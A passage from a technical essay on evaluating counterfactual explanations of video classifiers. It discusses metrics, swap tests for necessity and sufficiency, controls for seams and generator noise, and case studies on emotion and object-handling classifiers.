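| BTTF | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 19.03 | 275.44 |

The difference maps don't match the scores. BTTF's edits show a changed expression, while PGD's show noise, from which a viewer can't learn what the classifier uses to recognise anger or sadness. Wang and colleagues conclude that the existing scores can't evaluate video counterfactuals properly, and they call fair evaluation an open problem. Their criteria would disqualify PGD because they include actionability, which rules out changes to individual pixels, but none of the five scores measures it.

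The Shape-Moving comparison shows the opposite problem, where a score misses a large difference. The half-noised editor matched BTTF's SSIM of 0.95 although its FVD was about seven times as high. Its LPIPS was even better than BTTF's, at 0.14 against 0.20. SSIM is probably uninformative here because a small object on a plain background leaves most of each frame unchanged wherever the object moves.

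A low FVD can mean that the new movement is natural or that there is hardly any new movement, so the score can't be trusted on its own. On the emotion videos, BTTF's edits were about 500 times further from the originals than PGD's, as measured by FVD.

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a partial remedy for images. They split the classes into two groups, A and B, and edit every image towards a class in the other group. They then calculate FID between the edits and real training images from the group containing the target classes. Leaving an image unedited no longer gives a good score, because the original belongs to the wrong group. Unedited images scored 41.5 on this version of FID, and the three editing methods they compared scored between 17.6 and 27.9.

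The same approach could work for video, and an edit as faint as PGD's should then score about as badly as no edit. But this version of FID measures how closely edits resemble the target class, not what the target classifier used. It could therefore penalise edits that expose a shortcut, such as the "kicking" edits in which nobody kicks.

Realism ratings have a similar weakness. Augustin and colleagues had 20 volunteers rate 44 edits. One edit was supposed to turn a siamang into a gorilla but left the picture practically unchanged. Most volunteers (80%) found it realistic, but only 20% saw meaningful features of a gorilla.

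### When the scattered map is the faithful one

PGD's success depends on how easily noise can mislead the classifier. Wang and colleagues measured this as robust accuracy, the share of videos that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of movement (Shape-Moving) | 100.0% | 28.8% |
| Emotion | 98.9% | 0% |
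| Action | 54.2% | 35.8% |

The attack used ten steps and limited the total change to 20, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Spread evenly over the 12.6 million values of an emotion clip, that is about 0.006 per value, or between one and two levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale if colour values run from 0 to 1. Changes that small defeated a classifier that is otherwise right 98.9% of the time.

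The researchers trained the action classifier adversarially, adding attacked videos with their correct labels to the training data. About two thirds of its correct answers stayed correct under attack. Its accuracy on unattacked videos is low, even for 60 classes. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy, but without a conventionally trained version of the same classifier, we can't tell how much it reduced accuracy here.

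Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Take an invented classifier that multiplies each of the 12.6 million values by either +0.0001 or −0.0001, in no visible pattern, and adds up the results. Moving every value by 0.005 in the helpful direction raises the score by

$$12{,}600{,}000\times 0.0001\times 0.005 = 6.3 .$$

Brightening a mouth of 100 by 50 pixels by 0.1 throughout the 16 frames changes 240,000 values, each by twenty times as much. But the positive and negative weights largely cancel, so the score would typically move by less than 0.01. Even if every weight in the mouth had the same sign, the score would move by only 2.4.

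On a difference map with a fixed scale, the mouth would stand out and the noise would be invisible. A threshold mask set at 0.10, like LD-ViCE's on faces, would delete the noise, whose summed change is 0.015 per pixel, and keep the mouth, even though changing the mouth had almost no effect.

A real video network isn't a simple sum, and few are likely to be this extreme. But the emotion classifier's accuracy of 0% under attack shows that it responds strongly to scattered noise. An irrelevant change is defined here as one to which the output does not respond, so PGD's noise is relevant. A scattered map of that noise is therefore faithful, whereas a neat map of eyebrows and mouth corners may be plausible without being faithful.

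Not every scattered difference map shows only what the classifier uses. The autoencoder and the denoiser leave faint differences across the frame, and on a map these can look just like noise that changed the label.

### Features, or accidents of one network

Some researchers think that such noise contains real features of the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued this for images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered training images imperceptibly so that a classifier assigned them to another class, relabelled them with that class, and trained a new classifier on the result. The labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new classifier did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the faint changes must have carried information that helps to classify those images too. On this view, a classifier that uses such patterns has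 learned something true about its data that people can't see.

In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) made counterfactual image edits for several classifiers and checked whether other classifiers also assigned the edited images to the new class. Often they didn't. The paper argues that the editing method shouldn't be blamed for this, because the edits correctly show that the target classifier relies on features that matter little to the class. A user who learns this should trust the classifier less, however accurate it is.

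Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a classifier's output can have small local bumps that don't reflect its general behaviour. A search for the smallest change that flips the label is likely to find one of these bumps, even when a generator keeps every image realistic. They therefore ask for an edit that the classifier responds to strongly, so that it moves the image well across the boundary between classes.

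They also require an explanation to be understandable. Their example is a face that the classifier places almost exactly between "smiling" and "serious". Faintly changing a combination of unrelated pixels would be the smallest edit, but clearly changing only the mouth would be more useful. They would accept a worse-looking picture if it correctly showed which features the classifier used.

A difference map from a PGD attack shows that invisible noise can flip the classifier's prediction, which is worth knowing. But the maps for "sad" and "happy" would look much the same, so they can't show how the classifier distinguishes the two. An edit that shows only eyebrows is easier to read, but if the classifier relies partly on noise, that explanation is incomplete and the reader should know it.

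Whether the noise reflects the data or an accident of one network matters a great deal for improving the classifier. It matters less for explaining a particular decision, because the classifier still responded to the pattern even if the pattern is accidental.

### Borrowing gradients from a second model

Augustin and colleagues developed DVCE, the image method that aligns the target classifier's gradient with that of a more robust classifier. They added the second classifier because a diffusion model guided by an ordinary classifier alone hardly changed the image. The second classifier is adversarially trained, and the gradients of such classifiers tend to point towards changes people can recognise.

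Let $v$ be the target classifier's gradient and $w$ the robust classifier's. If the angle between them is at most 30 degrees, DVCE follows $w$. Otherwise it turns $w$ towards $v$ until the angle is exactly 30 degrees, which gives the direction

$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}+\sin 30^\circ\,\frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert},$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$. Since $u$ stays close to $v$, a small enough step along it still raises the target classifier's score for the new class.

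Wang and colleagues object that the edit then partly reflects the second classifier. Luu and colleagues go further, writing that the robust model mainly determines the edit when the two gradients differ strongly. The formula doesn't quite support that, because $v$ has a weight of 0.87 and $w_\perp$ only 0.5. But if the target's share is mostly noise, the diffusion model may smooth it away, and the visible part of the edit could still come mainly from the robust classifier.

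Augustin and colleagues' test of the angle suggests this. At 15 degrees or less, where the second model's weight is at most 0.26, the edits often showed no features of the new class. At 30 degrees and above, those features appeared in every example. The researchers therefore chose 30 degrees, to stay as close as they could to the target's gradient while still producing those features.

They replaced the robust model with two others and found that the edits varied no more across the models than across random seeds. This suggests that the choice of robust model matters little, but it doesn't show that the robust model contributes little to the edits. All three models had the same kind of adversarial training on ImageNet, so they could easily have pushed the edits in the same direction.

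Väth and colleagues ran a better control. They used DVCE to "explain" a network with random weights, whose gradients were therefore meaningless. The random network never gave the edited images the intended label, yet five trained classifiers, including the robust model, recognised the intended class in 14% to 23% of them. Without the robust model's gradient, that fell to between 0% and 4%. The robust model's gradient had evidently added the new class without guidance from the network being explained.

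They recommend discarding any edit that the target classifier doesn't assign the intended label. That would catch the random network, but not a trained target that happens to assign the intended label to the robust model's edit.

The robust model also produces much of the change that other classifiers recognise when the target is a real classifier. For ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier without adversarial training, removing the robust gradient lowered the flip rate only from 95% to 83%. But the share of edits that other classifiers assigned to the new class fell from 28–54%, depending on the classifier, to 1–20%. Most of the remaining flips seem to have come from patterns specific to ConvNeXt, which is some evidence for Bender and colleagues' view of the noise.

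Agreement between classifiers doesn't measure faithfulness. If the target uses a shortcut that the others never learned, a faithful edit will change only the target's prediction. A separately trained robust model may steer the edit away from that shortcut.

Bender and colleagues reduce this risk by training the second model to imitate the target. Their method follows the gradients of this smoother copy and stops once the original classifier changes its prediction. The copy should reproduce the target's broad patterns of behaviour, including its shortcuts. But its training deliberately removes sensitivity to noise, so the method rests on the assumption that such sensitivity isn't worth explaining. The method may not fully remove the risk, either. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, a later paper with Bender as first author, cites it as an example of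 gradient-based search that often produces adversarial noise.

### The generator as a filter

Neither BTTF nor LD-ViCE uses a second classifier. Their edits are readable largely because a diffusion model draws them. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that, for images, following the classifier's gradient directly in an autoencoder's latent space gave only imperceptible, adversarial changes, while adding a diffusion model gave more meaningful ones. The diffusion model's training makes some changes easier to draw than others.

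PGD could flip the emotion classifier's prediction with noise, and BTTF could flip it with facial movements, so at least two kinds of change were sufficient. BTTF's generator learned from videos of faces, so it can readily draw a frown but is unlikely to produce a precise pattern of noise. The facial movements in the edit therefore reflect what the generator could draw as well as what would change the classifier's prediction.

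The filter isn't perfect, as DVCE's failure without its robust model showed. BTTF makes many adjustments to change the emotion classifier's prediction, and nothing in its objective stops them from adding a faint adversarial pattern along with the frown. That pattern could contribute to the flip, or even cause it, while the frown accounts for nearly all the brightness on the difference map.

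## Testing whether a changed region carried the decision

To find out whether such a frown flipped the label, one can separate it from the rest of the edit and run the classifier again. A swap test does this by combining the edit with the original video. Let $S$ be 1 at the pixels of the region being tested and 0 everywhere else. Copying that region of the edit into the original video gives

$$x_S=(1-S)\odot x_{\mathrm f}+S\odot x_{\mathrm{cf}},$$

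while restoring the same region of the edit to its original state gives

$$x_{\setminus S}=S\odot x_{\mathrm f}+(1-S)\odot x_{\mathrm{cf}}.$$

The region is sufficient if $f(x_S)=y'$, meaning its changes alone flip the label. It is necessary if $f(x_{\setminus S})\neq y'$, meaning the other changes alone don't flip it. Both terms describe one edit of one video, not the original decision. A swap test can't examine a furrowed brow that the edit left unchanged, because swapping identical pixels has no effect.

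Watson and Gultchin (2021) propose a framework with formal measures of necessity and sufficiency, covering saliency-type explanations, rule lists and counterfactuals. For a collection of edited videos, the simplest measures are the share of edits in which the region was sufficient and the share in which it was necessary.

### Why both directions are needed

A hypothetical classifier adds up the effects of the changes and switches from "angry" to "sad" once the score has risen by 0.9. The table shows three edits of the same face.

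| Effects on the score | Copy in one change | Restore one change | Each change is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth +0.5, nose +0.5 | +0.5, still "angry" | +0.5, back to "angry" | necessary, not sufficient |
| Mouth +1.0, nose +1.0 | +1.0, "sad" | +1.0, still "sad" | sufficient, not necessary |
| Mouth, nose and microphone +0.5 each | +0.5, still "angry" | +1.0, still "sad" | neither |

A researcher would miss both the mouth and the nose in the first edit by only copying changes in, and in the second by only undoing them.

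In the third edit any two changes are enough, so the microphone fails both tests even though it contributes as much as the mouth. A region can therefore be relevant even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Copying in the microphone still raises the classifier's score by 0.5, so it's better to record scores than only labels.

Scores also help when there are more than two classes. If an edit changes the classifier's answer from "angry" to "sad", restoring the original mouth might change it to "neutral" rather than back to "angry". The scores for all three classes show how much each one changed.

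If the model predicts a number, one can measure what share of the change a region produces:

$$\frac{f(x_S)-f(x_{\mathrm f})}{f(x_{\mathrm{cf}})-f(x_{\mathrm f})}.$$

In a hypothetical example, editing a heart video lowers the predicted ejection fraction from 58 to 35. Copying only the edited ventricle into the original video lowers the prediction to 40, which is 18 of the 23 points, or 78%. Restoring only the original ventricle in the edited video raises the prediction from 35 to 50, which reverses 15 of the 23 points, or 65%. The two shares differ because the ventricle's effect depends partly on what surrounds it.

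### What a masked flip rate of 0.79 measures

LD-ViCE's threshold mask is effectively a swap test. It copies the larger changes into the original video and leaves out the rest, which gives $x_S$ with $S$ set to the mask. Its flip rate of 0.79 on faces therefore means that the large changes were sufficient in 79% of the videos, and that the small changes were necessary in the other 21%.

Varshney and colleagues' main results don't include the opposite test, which would undo the large changes and keep the small ones. Without that test, each group of videos could contain two quite different cases.

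| | Small changes alone flip the label | Small changes alone don't |
|---|---|---|
| Large changes alone flip it (79%) | either set is enough | only the large changes are needed |
| Large changes alone don't (21%) | only the small changes are needed | both sets are needed |

Only the upper right cell fits the explanation that LD-ViCE's clean maps suggest, that the visible facial changes carried the decision. We can't tell from the 0.79 how many videos belong there. The upper left cell may not be small, because noise too faint to pass LD-ViCE's threshold was enough to defeat the emotion classifier that Wang and colleagues attacked. The two papers used different classifiers, so this is only a reason to run the test. The test would need no new edits, only one more classifier pass per video.

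For the heart videos, the masked edits missed the requested ejection fraction by 3.07 points on average. Every request was for a shift of at least 10 points, so the large changes achieved at least about 70% of the requested shift overall, which again is evidence only of sufficiency.

### Inserting the changes from largest to smallest

A single threshold gives a single test. Khorram and Li (2022), in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, run a whole series of them on still images. Their COUT score (short for counterfactual transition) starts from the original image, sorts the pixels by how much the edit changed them, and copies the edited pixels in over $T$ steps, largest changes first. After each step, the classifier scores the mixed image $x^{(t)}$. For a class $k$, the average height of the resulting curve is

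$$\mathrm{AUPC}_k=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{f_k(x^{(t)})+f_k(x^{(t+1)})}{2},$$

and the final score subtracts the original class $c$ from the target class $c'$:

$$\mathrm{COUT}=\mathrm{AUPC}_{c'}-\mathrm{AUPC}_{c}.$$

The score lies between −1 and 1. Khorram and Li track both the original class and the target class because earlier tests of saliency maps tracked only the original, and an image can stop looking like a 4 without starting to look like a 9.

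In an invented case with two classes and four steps, one edit raises the probability of the target class from 0.05 to 0.60, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95. The average height of the probability curve is 0.74, and COUT is about 0.48. In another edit, the probability stays at 0.05 for the first two steps, then rises to 0.60 and 0.95, and COUT is −0.40. Both edits flip the label with the same confidence, but in the second, the pixels that changed most didn't affect the probability.

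On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, Khorram and Li turned 3s into 8s, 4s into 9s and 5s into 6s, and the reverse. Their own method scored 0.948 on COUT, while a PGD attack scored 0.471, although 99.8% of the attacked images got the intended label. COUT can therefore separate two methods that the flip rate can't. This was an easy case, though, because the attack changed the average pixel by 0.229, about three times as much as their own method did, so an ordinary measure of closeness would also have ranked it lower. The attack on the emotion videos was far fainter. If such noise raised the target score steadily as more pixels were added, the curve would be a straight line and COUT would be close to 0.

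A low COUT doesn't make noise irrelevant, since the classifier did respond to it. An edit can also have a COUT near 1 with useless changes all over the background if they are faint, because faint changes go in last, after the classifier's score has already risen. Large useless changes do lower COUT. In the four-region example, the microphone would go in first without moving the classifier's score.

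Luu and colleagues still used this definition in 2025. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) keeps the name but replaces the series of mixed images with a single ratio:

$$\mathrm{COUT}=\frac{\Delta f_{\mathrm{tgt}}}{\lVert\Delta h\rVert_2+\epsilon}.$$

The numerator is the increase in the target class's score, $\Delta h$ is the change in the classifier's internal features, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This version has the advantage of needing no patchwork images. But the classifier's features don't correspond to places in the picture, so we can't use the ratio to determine whether the mouth or the microphone mattered.

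### Finding the smallest region that brings the old label back

Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, work in the other direction. They begin with the edit and copy pieces of the original back into it until the classifier returns to the original class. (The work appeared at a 2022 workshop as *Discriminative Attribution from Paired Images*.) Write $x_H$ for the mixed image and $i$ for the original class. A mask's score is the probability it recovers,

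$$\Delta f(x_H)=f_i(x_H)-f_i(x_{\mathrm{cf}}),$$

and the search looks for a mask that is small but recovers a lot:

$$m_{\min}=\arg\min_m\;|m|-\Delta f(x_H).$$

Trying every mask is impossible, so Eckstein and colleagues rank the pixels first and then try different cut-offs. They rank them with saliency methods adapted to a pair of images. The adapted version of Integrated Gradients, for instance, gives pixel $k$ the value

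$$(x_{\mathrm{cf}}-x_{\mathrm f})_k\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_j\big(x_{\mathrm f}+\alpha(x_{\mathrm{cf}}-x_{\mathrm f})\big)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha,$$

where $j$ is the target class. The first factor is the pixel's change, and the integral is the classifier's average sensitivity to that pixel on the way from the original to the edit. An unchanged pixel gets zero, and so does a changed pixel that the classifier ignores throughout.

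Because this procedure restores original pixels, it tests whether a change was necessary for the flip. If the mouth and nose must change together to flip the decision, restoring either one undoes the flip, so the smallest mask may show only one of them. If either change is enough, the mask has to cover both. A search that copied changes into the original would need both regions in the first case and only one in the second. In either direction, the smallest mask can therefore omit a region that mattered.

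To compare rankings, Eckstein and colleagues plot the recovered probability against mask size and take the area under the curve, which they call the DAC score. A score near 1 means that a tiny region brings the old class back. They also score the plain difference map, ordinary saliency maps of one image, and random maps.

| Dataset | Best paired method | Difference map | Best ordinary saliency map | Grad-CAM | Random map |
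|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Synapses | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Odd or even number of triangles | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Which of three shapes is missing | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The most interesting images are electron-microscope pictures of synapses in fruit-fly brains, labelled with the chemical that each synapse releases. A network can identify the chemical from the picture but human experts can't, so nobody can rely on what looks plausible. The difference map scored 0.63 on these images, clearly better than chance but well below the two best paired methods, which scored 0.75 and 0.79. The other three paired methods scored about the same as the difference map, between 0.62 and 0.65. On the digits, the difference map did as well as any other method.

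Difference maps do fairly well in this comparison, partly because of the generator. Eckstein and colleagues used a cycle-GAN, a network trained to translate images between two classes and back, with an architecture that can easily learn to copy its input. They also kept only edits for which the classifier gave the target class a probability of at least 0.8. A video diffusion model that redraws every frame through an autoencoder may introduce more irrelevant changes.

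A later tool from the same group, QuAC, also uses the classifier to refine its edits, as Funke Lab's *Discriminative attribution from Counterfactuals* explains.

### Controls for a swap test

Interpreting a successful swap requires knowing how often swaps of other regions succeed. One set of random regions should match the tested region in area, and a second should match it in total change. Matching area alone can be too weak a test, because most of a frame may hardly differ between the two videos, and copying in a patch of unchanged wall has no effect. If a mouth of 500 pixels has an average change of 0.24, its total change is 120, and a stretch of wall with an average change of 0.02 would need 6,000 pixels to equal it.

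Suppose changing the brightest regions of the difference map flips the classifier's decision on 79% of videos, and changing random regions by the same total amount flips it on 75%. Location then hardly matters, and the map mostly shows that the editor made a large enough change. If the random regions flip the decision on only 10%, location matters a great deal. The random regions should also have outlines of similar length, because a scattered region has more boundary between edited and original pixels than a compact one.

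Random maps in the DAC comparison scored between 0.41 and 0.54. They scored above 0 because even a useless ranking restores the original completely once the mask covers the whole picture.

The unguided reconstruction is another control. Copying region $S$ from the reconstruction into the original shows how much the generator's redrawing changes the score without influence from the target classifier. If the reconstructed mouth raises the "sad" score nearly as much as the edited mouth does, the guided part of the change accounts for little of the increase. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) uses the composition test for still images. Calculating it separately for the mouth, the wall and the microphone would show where the generator is least reliable.

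A third control replaces the trained classifier with a randomised one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) made this a standard test for saliency maps. If a map stays much the same after random numbers replace the network's weights, it can't depend on what the network learned. For video edits, the equivalent would be to rerun the whole editor with a randomised classifier as the guide. If edits towards "sad" still reddened noses and lowered the corners of mouths, those changes would be coming from the generator or the text prompt. LD-ViCE's face edits would be a good place to try this, since the prompt names the target emotion.

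However, the random network's gradients may be so weak that the editor changes almost nothing, and the method would then pass for the wrong reason. Adjusting the guidance until both edits contain the same total change would make the comparison fairer. For images, Väth and colleagues included a random network in their tests of DVCE, which exposed the influence of the second, robust classifier.

### Planting the answer

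The most convincing control is a dataset where researchers know what the classifier should be using. They could add a small coloured square to the corner of every "sad" training clip, train a classifier, and edit "angry" clips towards "sad". A useful method should change the corner, and the swap test should show that the corner alone is enough to change the classifier's decision.

However, the classifier must have learned the planted feature. A dataset can contain two equally good signs of a class while the classifier uses only one, as with the two squares that Baumgartner and colleagues planted in their noisy images. Adding and removing the coloured square by hand in new clips would show whether the classifier uses it, before the editor is tested.

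Eckstein and colleagues ran a test of this kind on pictures of shapes. In one version, the class depends on which of three shapes is absent, which is hard to show with a map that can only highlight what is present. Integrated Gradients on the original picture alone scored 0.48, the same as a random map. The variant that compared the original with its edit scored 0.91, because the edit contains the missing shape.

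Funke Lab also tested QuAC on real synapses and on synthetic pictures of cells with known levels of protein clumping. Only the synthetic pictures allow a check against a known answer, because nobody knew the right answer for the synapses beforehand.

Passing such a test is a minimum requirement. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, call the usual planted shortcuts quite extreme, giving an example in which every man in the training data smiles and no woman does. Real shortcuts rarely hold in every case. If 70% of "sad" clips contained the coloured square, the classifier might use it as one hint among several, and an editor could flip the label without changing the square. A realistic series of tests would lower the share from 100% until the method stops finding the square.

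Jeanneret and colleagues also describe a problem with checking edits using a second network that recognises attributes such as smiles or youth. If those attributes occur together in its training data, the network's output for one may change when only the other has changed in the picture. The check would then attribute to the editor a change it didn't make.

### Agreement with a saliency map

Papers often compare a difference map with a saliency map and treat overlap as confirmation. The DAC comparison shows why this is weak evidence. On the synapses, Grad-CAM scored 0.28 and a random map 0.41, so restoring the areas Grad-CAM marked worked less well than restoring random areas. A difference map that closely matched Grad-CAM's map would have marked the wrong areas. On all four datasets, the difference map outscored every ordinary saliency map, so the saliency maps were less accurate than the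 map they would be used to check.

Overlap can also arise because both maps favour the same prominent objects. Suppose each map marks 10% of the frame. If the maps choose their pixels independently from the whole frame, 10% of the pixels in one will also be in the other. If the face fills 20% of the frame and each map independently marks a random half of the face, the overlap rises to 50%. This can happen even if neither map contains any information about which part of the face the classifier uses.

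Disagreement between the two maps is also hard to interpret, because each can be correct about something different. Even a single technique gives different results depending on whether it uses the edit. On the triangle images, Grad-CAM scored 0.43 in its ordinary form and 0.95 in its paired form, which does.

A saliency map can still suggest regions to test. If it marks the brow and the difference map marks the mouth, one can swap each region and see whether the classifier's output changes. The swap results are the evidence for whether a region carried the decision, and overlap between the two maps adds little to them.

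### Verifying the edit

Another kind of check tests whether an edit changed what it was supposed to change. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) use one as part of Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing, a procedure for vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. The researchers ask a model to explain its answer, pick out a visual feature that the explanation mentions, edit that feature and ask again.

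Image editors sometimes change too much or too little, so an automatic check comes before the second question:

1. A language model reads the edit instruction and identifies the target object.
2. A detector finds the object, and the segmentation tool SAM2 draws its outline. For an added object, they work on the edited image, since the original doesn't contain it.
3. The procedure widens the outline slightly to give a mask $M$.
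4. It aligns the edited image with the original, to remove small shifts of the whole picture.
5. It counts a pixel as changed if either its colour and edges or the local structure around it differ by more than a set amount.

With $\Delta(p)=1$ for a changed pixel and 0 otherwise, the edit passes if

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p\in M}\Delta(p)>0.10\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{|\overline M|}\sum_{p\notin M}\Delta(p)<0.30,$$

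where $\overline M$ is everything outside the mask. More than 10% of the pixels inside must change, and fewer than 30% outside. An edit that fails gets one more attempt, which rescues about a fifth of the failures, and the researchers drop the rest.

An edit can meet these limits even if most of the pixels it changes are in the background. If the object fills 5% of the picture, an edit could change 11% of the pixels inside the mask and 29% of those outside and still pass, with about 98% of its changed pixels in the background. Most edits are presumably much better than that, and the limits have to allow for imperfect editors. But an edit that passes isn't necessarily as local as a swap test requires.

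More importantly, the target model plays no part in the check. The result would be the same if the model ignored the edited object completely, and sometimes it apparently does. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, a model gives a racket's strings as a reason for its answer. The edit replaces the strings with a solid surface and passes the check, but the model gives the same answer and still refers to the strings. On 300 image-question pairs, even the best of the six models they tested had an average consistency score of only 0.60 out of 1. (The figure was 0.53 when a different language model chose the features and judged the answers, so it shouldn't be read too precisely.)

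Ding and colleagues treat a failed consistency test as evidence against an explanation, but a pass means only that they found no inconsistency. They also accept an unchanged answer when enough other evidence remains. A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen should still classify it as a car when the headlights are removed. Each feature is sufficient here and none is necessary, so a single edit can't show whether the model relies on the headlights.

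For a video classifier, a similar check could confirm that an edit stayed within the face. Step 4 would need care, because aligning each edited frame with its original could remove the movement that changed the class. The swap test would still be needed afterwards.

### Seams and broken movement

Swapping parts of two videos produces a third that neither a camera nor a generator made. If the classifier reacts to the joins, the swap test measures that reaction instead of the effect of the swapped region. Khorram and Li make this objection to an image method that pastes patches of one picture into another. They say the pasting creates irregular edges and makes the result less like a natural image.

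The error is systematic. A classifier might default to a class such as "neutral" when given an odd input. Copying the edited mouth into the original video would then fail to produce "sad", which makes the mouth look insufficient. Restoring the original mouth in the edited video would also fail to keep "sad", which makes the mouth look necessary. A seam can therefore produce the same pattern as two changes that must occur together. If the swapped videos keep landing in a class that is neither the original nor the target, the seams are probably the cause.

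Movement makes the problem worse. The white square starts in the same place in both videos, then moves right in the original and left in the edit. The difference map shows a patch on each side, and testing them separately seems natural. The table lists the columns that are white in each video.

| Frame | Original | Edit | Copy in the left patch only | Copy in the right patch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
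| 0 | 50–59 | 50–59 | 50–59 | 50–59 |
| 1 | 52–61 | 48–57 | 48–61 | 52–57 |
| 2 | 54–63 | 46–55 | 46–63 | 54–55 |
| 3 | 56–65 | 44–53 | 44–53 and 56–65 | none |

Copying in the left patch gives a block that widens and splits into two squares. Copying in the right patch gives a square that shrinks and disappears. No training video looks like either, so the label the classifier returns is weak evidence of how it recognises direction. The two patches are parts of one change, the new path of the square, and have to be swapped together, which in this video means swapping the entire edit.

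Dividing the video by time has the same difficulty. If frames 0 and 1 come from the original and frames 2 and 3 from the edit, the square's left edge goes from column 50 to 52, then to 46 and 44. At the join, the square jumps 6 columns to the left, three times its normal step. A classifier that outputs "left" might be responding to the later frames or to the jump.

Filling small gaps in the mask and blurring its edges can reduce these effects. Eckstein and colleagues do both, using a Gaussian blur with a width of 11 pixels. On a picture 128 pixels wide, that softens the joins a good deal but also makes it less clear which region is being tested. Blurring causes another problem in video. If an arm is down in the original and raised in the edit, blending the two equally produces two half-transparent arms.

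Flicker is easier to deal with. A pixel can stay in the mask for several frames if it qualifies in any of them. For a moving face, the region should follow the face, as the tubes of Kanehira and colleagues follow an object. The larger region includes some changes that the original mask left out, but it no longer adds flicker of its own.

A placebo swap can measure what remains of the seam effect. It uses the same mask but fills it with the unguided reconstruction $x_{\mathrm{den}}$:

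$$x_{\mathrm{placebo}}=(1-S)\odot x_{\mathrm f}+S\odot x_{\mathrm{den}}.$$

This video has joins in the same places and similar loss of detail inside them, but no guided change. If the classifier's score hardly changes, the joins are probably harmless. If it changes a lot, the ordinary swap test for that region is weak evidence. Another easy check is to move the boundary outwards by a few pixels and repeat the test, because a real effect of the mouth shouldn't depend on exactly where the cut runs through the cheek.

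One could also swap the compressed latents instead of the pixels and let the decoder generate the boundary. The transition would be smoother, but each latent value affects a patch of pixels over several frames, so some change would leak outside the region. Eckstein and colleagues mention a more drastic remedy from earlier work on saliency maps, retraining the classifier on altered images so that they are no longer outside its training distribution. However, the retrained classifier may use different features from the one that needs explaining.

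Sobieski and colleagues avoid most of the seam by having the generator fill the chosen region to match its surroundings. This works for a stationary part of an image, but it produces a new edit instead of testing the old one.

Swap tests therefore suit LD-ViCE's edits better than BTTF's. LD-ViCE's change to the skin around the nose stays in one place, so copying it across disturbs little else. In BTTF's edit, the actor steps to the right before raising his arms, so his arms move with the rest of his body. Removing the sidestep while keeping the cheer would require generating another video, because no choice of pixels to swap can separate the two.

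## What edits have shown about real video classifiers

Researchers have used counterfactual edits to explain classifiers of facial expressions, of actions with objects and of whole-body actions. They based their conclusions mostly on looking at the edited videos. They looked for evidence outside the edits in only one case, a retreat that the classifier labelled "kicking".

### Faces and a microphone

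Varshney and colleagues explained a publicly available classifier that chooses among seven emotions. Besides the edits with difference maps, they printed edits of 14 clips, two per emotion, with each clip turned into the six other emotions. Most of the changes are what a person would expect. In an edit from angry to sad, the brow relaxes, the corners of the mouth drop and the eyes look tearful. In one from fear to angry, the brow contracts, the mouth tightens and the eyes widen. The eyes also widen in edits towards fear, so a reader can't tell from that change alone how the classifier separates the two emotions.

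The microphone in one of the unmasked difference maps is harder to interpret. Varshney and colleagues call that area non-relevant, but they didn't run the classifier on it separately, so "non-relevant" reflects what people expect an emotion classifier to use.

Their explanation that the patch is diffusion noise has good support. The unguided reconstructions also show faint changes across the frame, and the text prompt names the scene, so the denoiser may redraw a microphone whatever the target emotion is. The maps concentrate on the face after masking, but this adds little support, because the mask removes small changes whether or not the classifier uses them.

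The classifier had reason to learn a microphone shortcut only if microphones appear more often with some emotions than with others in the training data. FERV39k includes official events, for example, and if the people at them mostly look neutral, a microphone would help predict the neutral label. Counting how often each emotion occurs with and without a microphone would show whether there is such a pattern, but Varshney and colleagues don't report those counts.

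A swap test on the microphone, run in both directions, would show whether the classifier uses it in this clip. To test whether the classifier uses microphones more generally, one could paint them out of many real clips and compare the score changes with those from painting out equally large patches of wall. If removing microphones changed the scores no more than removing wall, the noise explanation would be much stronger.

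### Breaking and overflowing

Something-Something V2 is a collection of short videos of people handling objects, with 174 classes such as "Pouring something into something". Varshney and colleagues edited a few of its videos to explain the classifier VideoMAE-Base. They describe these edits in words and pictures but give no flip rate.

Two edits change "Bending something so that it deforms" to "Bending something until it breaks". One brightens and deforms the object near the fold, which might represent a break. The other shows a visible break in the middle of a straw. Two more edits change pouring to "Pouring something into something until it overflows". The container looks fuller, but nothing spills.

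According to Varshney and colleagues, the classifier often assigns such edits to the target class with high confidence, even though the breaks are weak and the overflow is missing. They suspect that the classifier relies on biases in the dataset or on background and context, but they did not check this further.

The difference maps alone would make the classifier look better than the edited videos do. They are bright around the fold and the top of the container, where a break or an overflow should appear. Masking confines the changes further but doesn't make the break any clearer. Because a map shows where the pixels changed and not what they now depict, a reader who saw only the maps could reasonably conclude that the classifier detects breaking and overflowing.

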